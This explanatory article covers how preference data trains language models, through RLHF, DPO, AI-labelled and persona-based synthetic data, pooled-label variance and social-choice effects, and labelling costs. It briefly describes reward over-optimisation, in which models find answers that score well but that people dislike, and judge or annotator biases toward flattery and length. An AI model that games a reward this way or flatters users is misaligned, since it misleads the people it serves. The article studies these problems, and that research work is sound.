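# Synthetic substitutes for human preference data, and what preference datasets leave out about personal differences

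## How language models are trained on preferences, human and synthetic

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, one word or word fragment at a time, from a very large body of writing. Good prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further in a stage called post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. Then they train it on preference data, which consists of prompts, two or more responses to each, and which response someone preferred. Developers use comparisons because qualities such as politeness or tone rarely have one correct form, and because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Training on these preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

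Annotators compare the responses and label them. Their work is expensive, and developers now have language models do part of it. In synthetic preference data, a model supplies the label, and often the prompt and responses too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the exact balance between human and AI data in the latest models as unknown.

### One comparison, from prompt to update

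*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, takes its running example from PRISM. This dataset contains feedback by 1,500 people from 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models. One participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. In the usual notation, the prompt is x, the preferred response is y_w (for "winner") and the other is y_l (for "loser").

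The label contains little information. Zuma had left office in 2018, so the participant probably chose the response because it was correct, but a researcher cannot tell from the label whether the participant liked the added caution or merely tolerated it. The chosen response also only has to be better than the one alternative shown. Lambert points out that a comparison can be useful for training even when both answers are wrong. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a binary label before training.

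To learn from such labels one needs a rule that connects choices to quality. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that an annotator who sees prompt x prefers response y₁ to response y₂. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for how good y is as an answer to x. Nobody observes the reward directly, so it has to be inferred from annotators' choices. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A reward difference of 1.5 gives the higher-reward response a probability of about 0.82, and a difference of 3 gives it about 0.95. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding ten to every reward doesn't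 change it.

A reward model learns these numbers from preference data. Developers typically take a language model and replace the final layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a score. For each record the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is large when the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. Suppose an early version scores the Zuma answer 1.5 points above the Ramaphosa answer, which the participant chose. It gives the participant's choice a probability of 0.18, the loss is 1.70, and the update moves the two scores strongly towards the right order. If the Ramaphosa answer were 1.5 points ahead instead, the loss would be 0.20 and the scores would move much less. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected such labels from about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT.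 Each contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

The trained reward model then replaces the annotators. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this step, without any human labels. They also subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model, β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities of response y to prompt x under the model in training and the starting model, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data. Beyond these, as Liu and colleagues explain, optimisation tends to find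 answers that score well but that people dislike, such as very wordy ones.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution: a model whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the loss for one record contains only the language model's own probabilities:

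loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

The two models are identical at the start of training, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives the participant's choice a probability of one half. The update raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and lowers that of the Zuma answer. It gives a lot of weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly and little to pairs that it already orders correctly. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Like the older method, DPO assumes a single reward per response and the Bradley-Terry link, but it doesn't need a reward model or fresh sampling during training.

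### What a model can supply

Both methods work the same way whether a person or a model produced the record, so a developer can replace any of the record's three parts. Replacing the responses is the least controversial, because models already write them in most "human" preference data, including the South African example. Such data is human mainly because people provide the labels.

Some researchers replace only the human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) took collections of Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues that people had already labelled and had a Google model, PaLM 2, label the same pairs again. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Others also have models write prompts. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used 42,496 human-written prompts intended to draw out harmful answers and another 140,335 that a language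 model wrote in the same style.

In current pipelines, the prompts, responses and preference labels can all be synthetic. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model a persona (a short description of a person) drawn at random from a public collection, and had it write an opening message that such a person might send. The same model wrote the rest of the conversation, ending with two candidate responses generated from different random seeds. A larger model then compared the two candidates 32 times, in random order, and the majority decided the label. This produced 105,005 conversations for general helpfulness and 109,624 for summarisation. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a single model to write the prompts and responses and to judge its own responses.

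Personas in these two pipelines vary only what the prompts are about. The judge compares the responses without seeing the persona, so a dataset with a hundred thousand personas can still reflect a single set of preferences.

### How models make labels

Some preference labels don't require anyone to judge the responses. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer prompts a model once with the letter rule and once without it, pairs both poems with the full request, and marks the first as preferred. Similarly, a correct answer to a math problem can be marked as preferred over an incorrect one. Such labels are cheap and mostly right, but they cover only what a rule can check, so developers need a substitute for human opinion for everything else.

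The most common substitute is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. Lee and colleagues used a prompt with an introduction describing the task, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token, rather than its written answer, and rescaled them to sum to one, giving a soft label such as 0.6 against 0.4. Judges, especially small ones, tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues ran each pair twice with the order reversed and averaged the results. They also tried having the judge write out its reasoning first. In a variant, the judge rates a single response from 1 to 10, and the rating serves as the reward during reinforcement learning, without a reward model.

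Asking a judge the same question repeatedly makes its label more stable. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes per pair, and on average 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority. They warn that a judge can be this consistent and still not reflect human preferences.

Constitutional AI adds written principles to the judge's prompt. *Constitutional AI* uses 16 principles, with one picked at random for each comparison. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The judge is given the conversation, the principle and two responses, and the label again comes from the probabilities it assigns to the two options. Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, and forcing them into the range from 40 to 60 percent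 led to better behaviour. In the resulting dataset, a model labelled the 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness and people labelled the 135,296 for helpfulness. The list of principles can also be much shorter. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tests a constitution built around doing what is "best for humanity", which discouraged certain problematic traits almost as well as principles aimed at those traits.

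*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that this method still relies on human preferences, because designers choose principles specific enough to carry at least some of their own preferences into the labels. The method therefore replaces many judgments from a pool of annotators with a few from a design team, although one variant, Inverse Constitutional AI, has a model derive the principles from human annotations.

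A trained reward model can also label preferences. It scores both responses, and the one with the higher score is marked as preferred. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes PersonalLLM, a synthetic dataset for research on individual taste that treats each of eight existing reward models as a user. Blending the scores of several reward models produces more users. These simulated users differ in whatever ways the reward models differ, and it is an open question whether human tastes differ in similar ways.

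Persona prompting aims to capture personal taste more directly. The judge receives a description of someone and predicts which response that person would prefer. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested this with real people's profiles and choices. On PRISM, GPT-4 picked the participant's own choice 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers attribute much of the shortfall to what they call persona sparsity. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals little about which drinks they like. When the judge also rated its certainty from 1 to 100, it was right in 91% of the cases it rated as highly certain, but those made up only 120 of 991. These are old models, but part of the difficulty is missing information about the person, which a better model cannot fully make up for.

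Later methods therefore give the judge more information. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 was more accurate when its prompt included PRISM participants' stated preferences, and also when it first inferred a persona. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) shows the judge examples of one evaluator's earlier decisions. The judge first predicts whether that evaluator prefers either response, and then which one. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used personas to produce preference labels in bulk and trained a small model to combine the scores of several judges, each with its own rubric.

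How much these judges' errors matter depends partly on whether they are random or systematic. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models a human label as the true reward plus random noise that averages zero, and an AI label as the true reward plus a fixed bias, for example towards long or confident answers. The noise averages out as data accumulates, but the bias remains and training amplifies it. This contrast is too simple, because human annotators also share biases, such as a liking for flattery and length, and adding more annotators will not cancel them. The formula also includes only one true reward, so when two people sincerely disagree, at least one of their labels counts as noise.

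### Writing the person into the reward

The Bradley-Terry formula includes the prompt and the responses but not the annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, this implies that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. One common fix gives each annotator a reliability parameter that multiplies the difference in reward. This allows for careless annotators, but as long as the parameter is positive, the formula still assumes that everyone ranks the responses in the same order.

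Personalisation means adapting a model's responses to one user's preferences instead of the pooled preferences of many. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, the reward r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), where u is the user, and the choice rule becomes

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, u) = σ( r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u) )

Two people can now rank the same pair in opposite orders without either being wrong. One may prefer the bare answer "Cyril Ramaphosa", while the other prefers the same name with a caution attached. In practice, u may be an identification number, a written profile, a set of past choices, or a list of numbers that the model learns for each person. The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for each user, which requires a lot of data from each one. All of these approaches need records of who chose what, but standard practice discards that link by taking a majority vote over annotators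 before training.

Synthetic preference data can therefore fall short as a replacement for human data in two ways. A model trained on it might be worse on average, over all the people who will use it, or the data might not reproduce how those people differ, so that the simulated choices don't vary with u as the real ones do. A judge that always picked the more popular response could avoid the first problem but not the second, because its choices wouldn't vary with u at all. Disagreement among simulated users isn't enough either, since they can disagree more often than real users do. Dong and colleagues counted the pairs on which at least one user departed from the others. The share was 100% in P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset whose makers assigned the users opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, and 49% among five real annotators of Reddit summaries.

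## What pooled preference labels keep and what they lose

Suppose a developer shows many people the same prompt with two responses, X and Y, and half of them choose X. If the developer keeps only this pooled share, without a record of who chose what, very different populations could explain it. Two groups might want opposite things, people within a group might disagree, or everyone might be undecided and choose differently on another day. Simulated people can reproduce the pooled share with any of these patterns, so they can match it even when their pattern differs from that of the real population.

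### Three parts of the variance

Count a choice of X as 1 and a choice of Y as 0. If a share P of all choices go to X, the variance of the choice is P(1 − P), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when choices split evenly. Now give each person i a probability p_i of choosing X. This is the share of X choices the person would make over many repetitions of the question, without remembering earlier answers. Let P_g be the average of these probabilities in group g, and let E[…] stand for an average over the population. The variance then splits exactly:

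P(1 − P) = Var(P_g) + E[Var(p_i | g)] + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

Var(P_g) is the between-group variance. E[Var(p_i | g)] is the variance between people in the same group, and E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is the variance in one person's answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A dataset with one label per person shows only the sum of the last two terms, which is the within-group variance. Each p_i applies to a single question, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the same annotator may be highly reliable on some prompts and much less so on others.

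Take two groups of equal size, G and H. In G, 60% choose X, and in H, 40% do. The pooled share is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the pooled share, which makes the between-group variance 0.1² = 0.01, or 4% of the total. The correlation between group and choice is the square root of that fraction, 0.2. Two simulators that get the groups wrong produce the same pooled share:

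| | G chooses X | H chooses X | Pooled share | Variance explained by group | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% | 4% | 0.2 |
| Exaggerating simulator | 90% | 10% | 50% | 64% | 0.8 |
| Flat simulator | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

All three rows pass a check of the pooled share, but the differences between them matter to anyone who uses the simulator to test personalisation. A method that uses only a person's group can predict 60% of real choices, 90% of the exaggerating simulator's choices and 50% of the flat simulator's.

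Comparing simulated and real choices person by person doesn't reveal the exaggeration either. If simulated choices depend only on the group, the exaggerating simulator, with its 90/10 split, matches a real person's choice 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while a simulator with the correct 60/40 split matches it only 52% of the time. The simulator that misrepresents the population therefore scores higher on individual accuracy, so researchers also have to compare the spread of choices.

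### People who waver and people who are settled

Group membership explains only 4% of the variance in the real choices, but information about individuals could still improve predictions a lot. In group G, 60% choose X. Each member might choose X with probability 0.6 every time, or 60% of members might always choose X and the other 40% always choose Y. One label per person can't distinguish these cases, because both give 60% for X and a variance of 0.24.

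Suppose 60% of pooled labels favour X. If each person chooses X 60% of the time, all of the variance in the labels is within people. The best predictor then guesses X for everyone and is right 60% of the time, however much it knows about each person. If 60% of people always choose X and the rest never do, all of the variance is between people, and a predictor that knows each person's preference is always right. Mixtures fall between these cases. For example, if 60% of people choose X 80% of the time and the rest choose it 30% of the time, the pooled share is still 60%, a quarter of the variance is between people, and the best personalised predictor is right 76% of the time.

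Dong and colleagues call the gap between a pooled reward model's accuracy and people's consistency with their own answers the room for personalisation. They think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, whereas synthetic users in datasets such as P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are perfectly consistent by construction. A personalisation method can therefore score higher on such users than it could on people. But consistency is only a rough guide to the highest accuracy a method can reach. Members of the wavering group repeat their own answer just 52% of the time, but a predictor that always guesses X is right about their answers 60% of the time.

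Real annotators probably include both kinds of people, and the same person can be settled on one question and waver on another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places labels on a spectrum, from stable preferences through weak or context-dependent ones to answers with no underlying preference. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model people who waver because their strong priorities conflict in a particular case, not because they are indifferent. A forced choice hides this conflict and can distort their choices. In the model, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately.

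### What a second label recovers

Two labels per person are enough to distinguish a group of wavering people from a group of settled ones. When everyone in group G answers the same question twice, 36% choose X both times if they waver (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 60% if they are settled. Subtracting the square of the pooled share (0.36) gives the variance between people, which is 0 for the wavering group and 0.24 for the settled one.

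Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn this subtraction into a general method. They train a model on pairs of labels from the same annotator to predict how often both choices go a given way, then compute the variance between people from its predictions. The two labels can come from different prompts because the model learns to generalise across prompts. Preference datasets often lack repeated questions, but the method needs only a record that the same person gave both labels. The researchers prove that without such a record, no estimator in a broad class covering most practical learning methods can reliably recover this variance, even with unlimited data.

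*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each person as a list of weights on the features of a response. The person's utility (how much they value the response) is the weighted sum of those features. One comparison per person, over many people, identifies the average weights and therefore the response with the highest average utility, but not the variance of the weights. Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, including the variance. A single comparison is also enough if people answer only when their preference is strong.

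These proofs assume that researchers can find pairs of responses that differ in any direction they choose, which is difficult in practice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, no number of labels per person will reveal that difference.

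### How reward learning combines people who disagree

A standard reward model gives each response one score, so it has to combine these people's preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry reward learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

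The proof rests on what happens when the training loss reaches its minimum. There the learned rewards r̂ satisfy, for every response a,

Σ_b σ( r̂(a) − r̂(b) ) = Σ_b p(a, b)

where the sums run over the alternatives b, and p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. The right side is the response's actual record of wins, and the left side is the record that the model predicts for it. The left side rises with r̂(a), so a response with a better record must have a higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO produces the same order.

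Suppose 60% of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. B has the higher average utility, 4 compared with 0.6, but A wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks A first. It would still do so if the minority valued B at 1,000, because it ranks responses by Borda count, which depends only on where a response stands in each person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money.

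Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are only two responses, but with three it can overrule the majority. In a second example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, with the responses renamed here, P has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Q has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the others, and R has a utility of 2 for everyone. P has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to both Q and R. But Q has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for P, because 90% of people prefer Q to R.

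Borda count can be a reasonable rule because it favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But Borda count also makes responses blander. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Borda count puts medium summaries first, for an average utility of 1. Giving everyone long summaries would yield 1.33, and giving each reader their favourite would yield 3. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from personalisation, which requires knowing each reader's type.

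### What changes when the assumptions do not hold

The theorem assumes that people always choose the response they value more, that every pair is equally likely to appear, and that data are unlimited. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice.

If people choose with some randomness, pooled labels partly reflect how strong their preferences are. Suppose everyone in the example with A and B follows their own Bradley-Terry formula. The people who value A at 1 and B at 0 choose A 73% of the time, and those who value B at 10 almost never choose it. A then wins 44% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.73), so B ranks first, in line with average utility. But the ranking depends on how random the choices are. If people were twice as sensitive to differences in utility, A would win 53% and rank first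 again.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility a trained model can lose when people choose in this noisy way. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how sharply people respond to differences in utility. They measure the loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average under the trained model. With one comparison per person, this ratio is at least about β/2 on some population for every training method. At β = 5, people facing the largest possible difference choose correctly 99% of the time, but the worst case leaves about 40% of the achievable utility. Standard reward learning has a worse guarantee than Nash learning, which works directly with the pairwise win rates. Typical populations may lose much less than these worst cases.

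The ranking also depends on which responses people compare. Without R in the example above, P would rank first, even though nobody's opinion of P or Q had changed. Shirali and colleagues tested how common such reversals could be on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, treating the answer options as responses and estimating how much different political groups valued each. Changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda order for 306 questions and the top option for 136. This matters especially when a model writes the responses, because it may produce many versions of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding near-duplicates can change the rewards that standard reward learning assigns to the other responses. They propose giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, which requires choosing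 how to measure similarity.

Halpern and colleagues explain that taking a majority vote on each pair before training replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. P moves from second place to first because it wins both of its contests. An LLM judge that agreed with the human majority on every pair would have the same effect, so a reward model trained on its labels could rank responses differently from one trained on the individual human labels.

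A reward model also can't score each response independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a reward model whose scores must be weighted sums of fixed features can rank response A below response B even when every annotator prefers A. Richer reward models can have the same problem.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average utility give the same order when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The example with A and B violates this condition, because opinions of B vary far more than opinions of A. In general, no algorithm can recover average utility from anonymous comparisons. For example, if everyone values A at 0, B is better on average when half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, but worse on average when half value B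 at 1 and half at −3. The labels split evenly in both cases. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by giving everyone's list of weights the same overall size, so nobody can care ten times as much as someone else about everything.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. They tested it on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, using GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data under the opposite criterion so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which criterion applied. The prompt and response accounted for 53% of the estimated variation in scores for the mixed labels, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone. The method thus detected that something was missing, but it doesn't show whether the missing part is a difference between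 people, one person's wavering or a change in instructions.

### What a full substitute has to match

The simulated population should match the real one on average, choosing each response in every pair as often as real people do. If each pair also appears equally often in both datasets, the simulated labels are enough to reproduce a standard reward model, because Bradley-Terry training then depends only on the share of labels favoring each response. A developer who wants one model for everyone needs nothing more from the labels, although that model will share the faults of one trained on human labels.

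Simulated preferences should vary as much as real ones do between groups, between people within a group, and within one person. Some simulators exaggerate the differences between groups, and others flatten them. Perfectly consistent simulated users lack the variation found within one person, even if their group averages are exact.

A simulator of human preferences has to reproduce which people hold which preferences. Suppose groups G and H are the same size, and 60% of G and 40% of H choose X. A simulator that swaps these percentages has the correct pooled share and between-group variance, but its correlation between belonging to G and choosing X is −0.2 instead of 0.2. A simulated person's choices also have to be correlated across prompts as a real person's are. Suppose 60% of real people always prefer short answers, and a simulator picks a new random 60% for each prompt. Its share is right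 on every prompt, but a simulated person's past choices are useless for predicting the next one. A personalised model has to make exactly this kind of prediction.

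## What human preference feedback costs

Predicting one person's choices takes many comparisons from that person. Developers rarely publish what they pay for human comparisons. The available figures are estimates by researchers and journalists, based on crowdworkers' wages, price lists and vendors' accounts, and they cover different kinds of work.

### From crowdworker pay to $1.30

Banerjee and colleagues wanted to know which kind of data improves a model more for the same money, so they needed a price for each. They used $1.30 for a human comparison, based on an Anthropic dataset. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report that they paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for that dataset. Dividing that sum by the roughly 39,000 samples in the paper gives about $1.54 per sample, and dividing by the roughly 45,000 in the public release gives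 about $1.33.

The samples in the paper are whole conversations, though, not single comparisons. A worker tried to make a chatbot say something harmful, usually over one to four turns, and after each turn picked the more harmful of two responses. Workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. So $1.30 pays for a conversation that someone had to think up and write, often with several comparisons in it. Each comparison might cost much less if the worker only had to read and choose.

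Including other omitted costs would raise the price. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineers' time and computing increase the total at least tenfold, to about $15 per conversation. Banerjee and colleagues counted only annotators' labour, to match the narrow scope of their synthetic price. They checked their conclusions at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, a small range for such an uncertain figure. Wages also depend on where the annotators live. Ganguli and colleagues' workers could earn at least $15 an hour. Under the contract for *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers' average pay was $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, still about twice the local average or more.

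An earlier estimate, by Lee and colleagues in 2023, used the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words for classification. A Reddit post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, which gives $0.67 per label. This covers reading and choosing but not training annotators, and it rises with the length of the text. The texts in HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, are about three times as long as those in the Reddit data, so the same method gives about $2 per label. Banerjee and colleagues used $1.30 for both datasets.

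### What a model's label costs

Companies that host language models charge per token (a word or word fragment), with separate rates for input and output. Using a public price list from July 2026, Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of the helpfulness conversations at $15.56 to generate and $1,052.67 to judge, or $0.0102 for each of some 105,000 finished pairs. Summarisation cost $12.64 for generation and $2,111.78 for judging, or $0.0194 per pair.

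Judging accounts for about 99% of the cost because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. For each helpfulness vote, it read about 280 tokens and wrote about 390, which cost roughly 0.03 cents. With a single vote, each pair would have cost about 0.05 cents in total. The researchers discarded about half of the conversations they generated, but they did so before judging, so they wasted less than $10.

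Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label 11 times as much. They assumed that a model would make two passes over each pair, reading 830 tokens and writing 61 each time, at GPT-4's list price, although they used PaLM 2 for their actual labels. At the 2026 rates for Banerjee and colleagues' judge, the same two passes would cost about $0.0006, a hundredth as much. In the 2026 estimate, a human label costs about 127 times as much as an AI label for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summarisation, even though each AI label uses 32 votes instead of two.

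AI feedback can be expensive. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates the cost of a judge that searches the web to check facts while a model trains. With 32,768 answers per training step and one search per answer, at $35 per thousand searches, 300 steps would cost $344,064 in search fees alone. The paper's own method, which derives the reward from a model's internal features, used about $3,800 of computing for the same number of steps.

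### Contracts, discarded batches and stale labels

Larger developers usually buy human data from a vendor that recruits and manages the annotators. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 over six weeks. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, including corner cases, and the vendor delivers a batch every week. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer hopes the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five. Buyers throw out much of the first batches, as Lambert also notes in *Lecture 8*. If a buyer discards a third of the data, each remaining comparison costs 50% more.

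Buying preference data involves difficulties beyond the price per label. Vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and buyers have to book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. According to Lambert, some vendors delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Teams also need a working training pipeline before the first batch arrives, or they can't tell the vendor what to change.

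Developers also can't stockpile labels, because each round of training changes how the model answers and makes old labels less useful. Preference data seems to work best when it is on-policy, meaning the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. The model learns little from a label that penalises a mistake it no longer makes, and it may have new habits that no annotator has seen. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Lambert admits that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, but if it is real, human feedback is a recurring expense. A developer can rerun an LLM judge on new responses whenever the model changes, without negotiating a new contract.

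Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first because of its price, and expects larger operations to add human feedback later.

### Expert rates and total spending

The leading laboratories increasingly hire specialists, so crowdworkers' wages are a poor guide to what these laboratories now pay. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. At the top rates, ten minutes spent comparing two responses would cost $20 for a software engineer and about $67 for an attorney.

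Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume that each expert example costs $100. At that price, the 600 training examples for SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, would have cost $60,000, against $360 for the computing. They acknowledge that the $100 is a guess, but even at $10 per example, the data would cost about 17 times as much as the computing. These examples have checkable answers, so they aren't preference data, and an expert's comparison could cost less than a written example. Lambert's $500,000 would buy about 385,000 comparisons at $1.30 each, or 5,000 at $100.

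The vendor also takes a share. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) cites documents showing that Mercor, a startup that hires professionals to teach and grade models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. A Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), adds that about two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, so clients pay about $1.50 for every dollar of wages. At that markup, $1.30 of crowdworker pay would cost the client $1.95. By August 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of at least $133 each, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026).

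Estimates for the whole market are rougher. The blogger willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, puts spending across all vendors at about $7 billion a year, excluding the laboratories' internal work. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Zhu and Kang calculate that data vendors' revenue in 2024 was 3.1 times the cost of computing for six leading models. This ratio makes data look more dominant than it is, because it compares the vendors' total revenue with the cost of the final training runs alone, leaving out earlier experiments and the building of data centres. These totals show that laboratories will pay a lot for human expertise, but none of them separates preference comparisons from other purchases, such as worked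 solutions and simulated software for models to practise on.

### Why personalisation multiplies the bill

A shared dataset costs less per user as a product grows. Ten thousand comparisons at $1.30 each cost $13,000, or about a cent per user for a product with a million users. Comparisons that record one person's taste mainly help that person, so the total cost rises with every user added.

| Data collected | Comparisons | Human, at $1.30 | Synthetic, at $0.0102 |
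|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, for one shared model | 10,000 | $13,000 | $102 |
| 300 from one person | 300 | $390 | $3 |
| 2 from each of 1,000 people | 2,000 | $2,600 | $20 |
| 100 from each of 1,000 people | 100,000 | $130,000 | $1,020 |

A company might avoid the $390 by collecting comparisons from its users for free. Lambert describes chat applications that already show some users two answers side by side or offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. But at one minute each, 300 comparisons take five hours, and few users would spend that long to get slightly better answers.

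The number of comparisons needed depends on the purpose. Under the assumptions of Ge and colleagues, two per person are enough to identify how tastes vary across a population, so the comparisons in the $2,600 row could in principle be used to estimate how much there is to personalise. Predicting what a particular person will choose takes many more comparisons from that person, unless the method can also use data from people with similar tastes.

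The table leaves out the cost of finding each person. If recruiting, screening and instructing someone costs f, and N people each make m comparisons at price c, then

total cost = N × (f + m × c)

If f is $10, recruitment raises the cost of two comparisons from each of 1,000 people from $2,600 to $12,600, but it raises the cost of 100 comparisons from each only from $130,000 to $140,000. Recruitment therefore matters most in studies that need a little data from each of many people. Ordinary crowdwork often collects most of its data from a few people. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the conversations. This is economical for filling a pooled dataset, but it's a poor way to learn how people differ.

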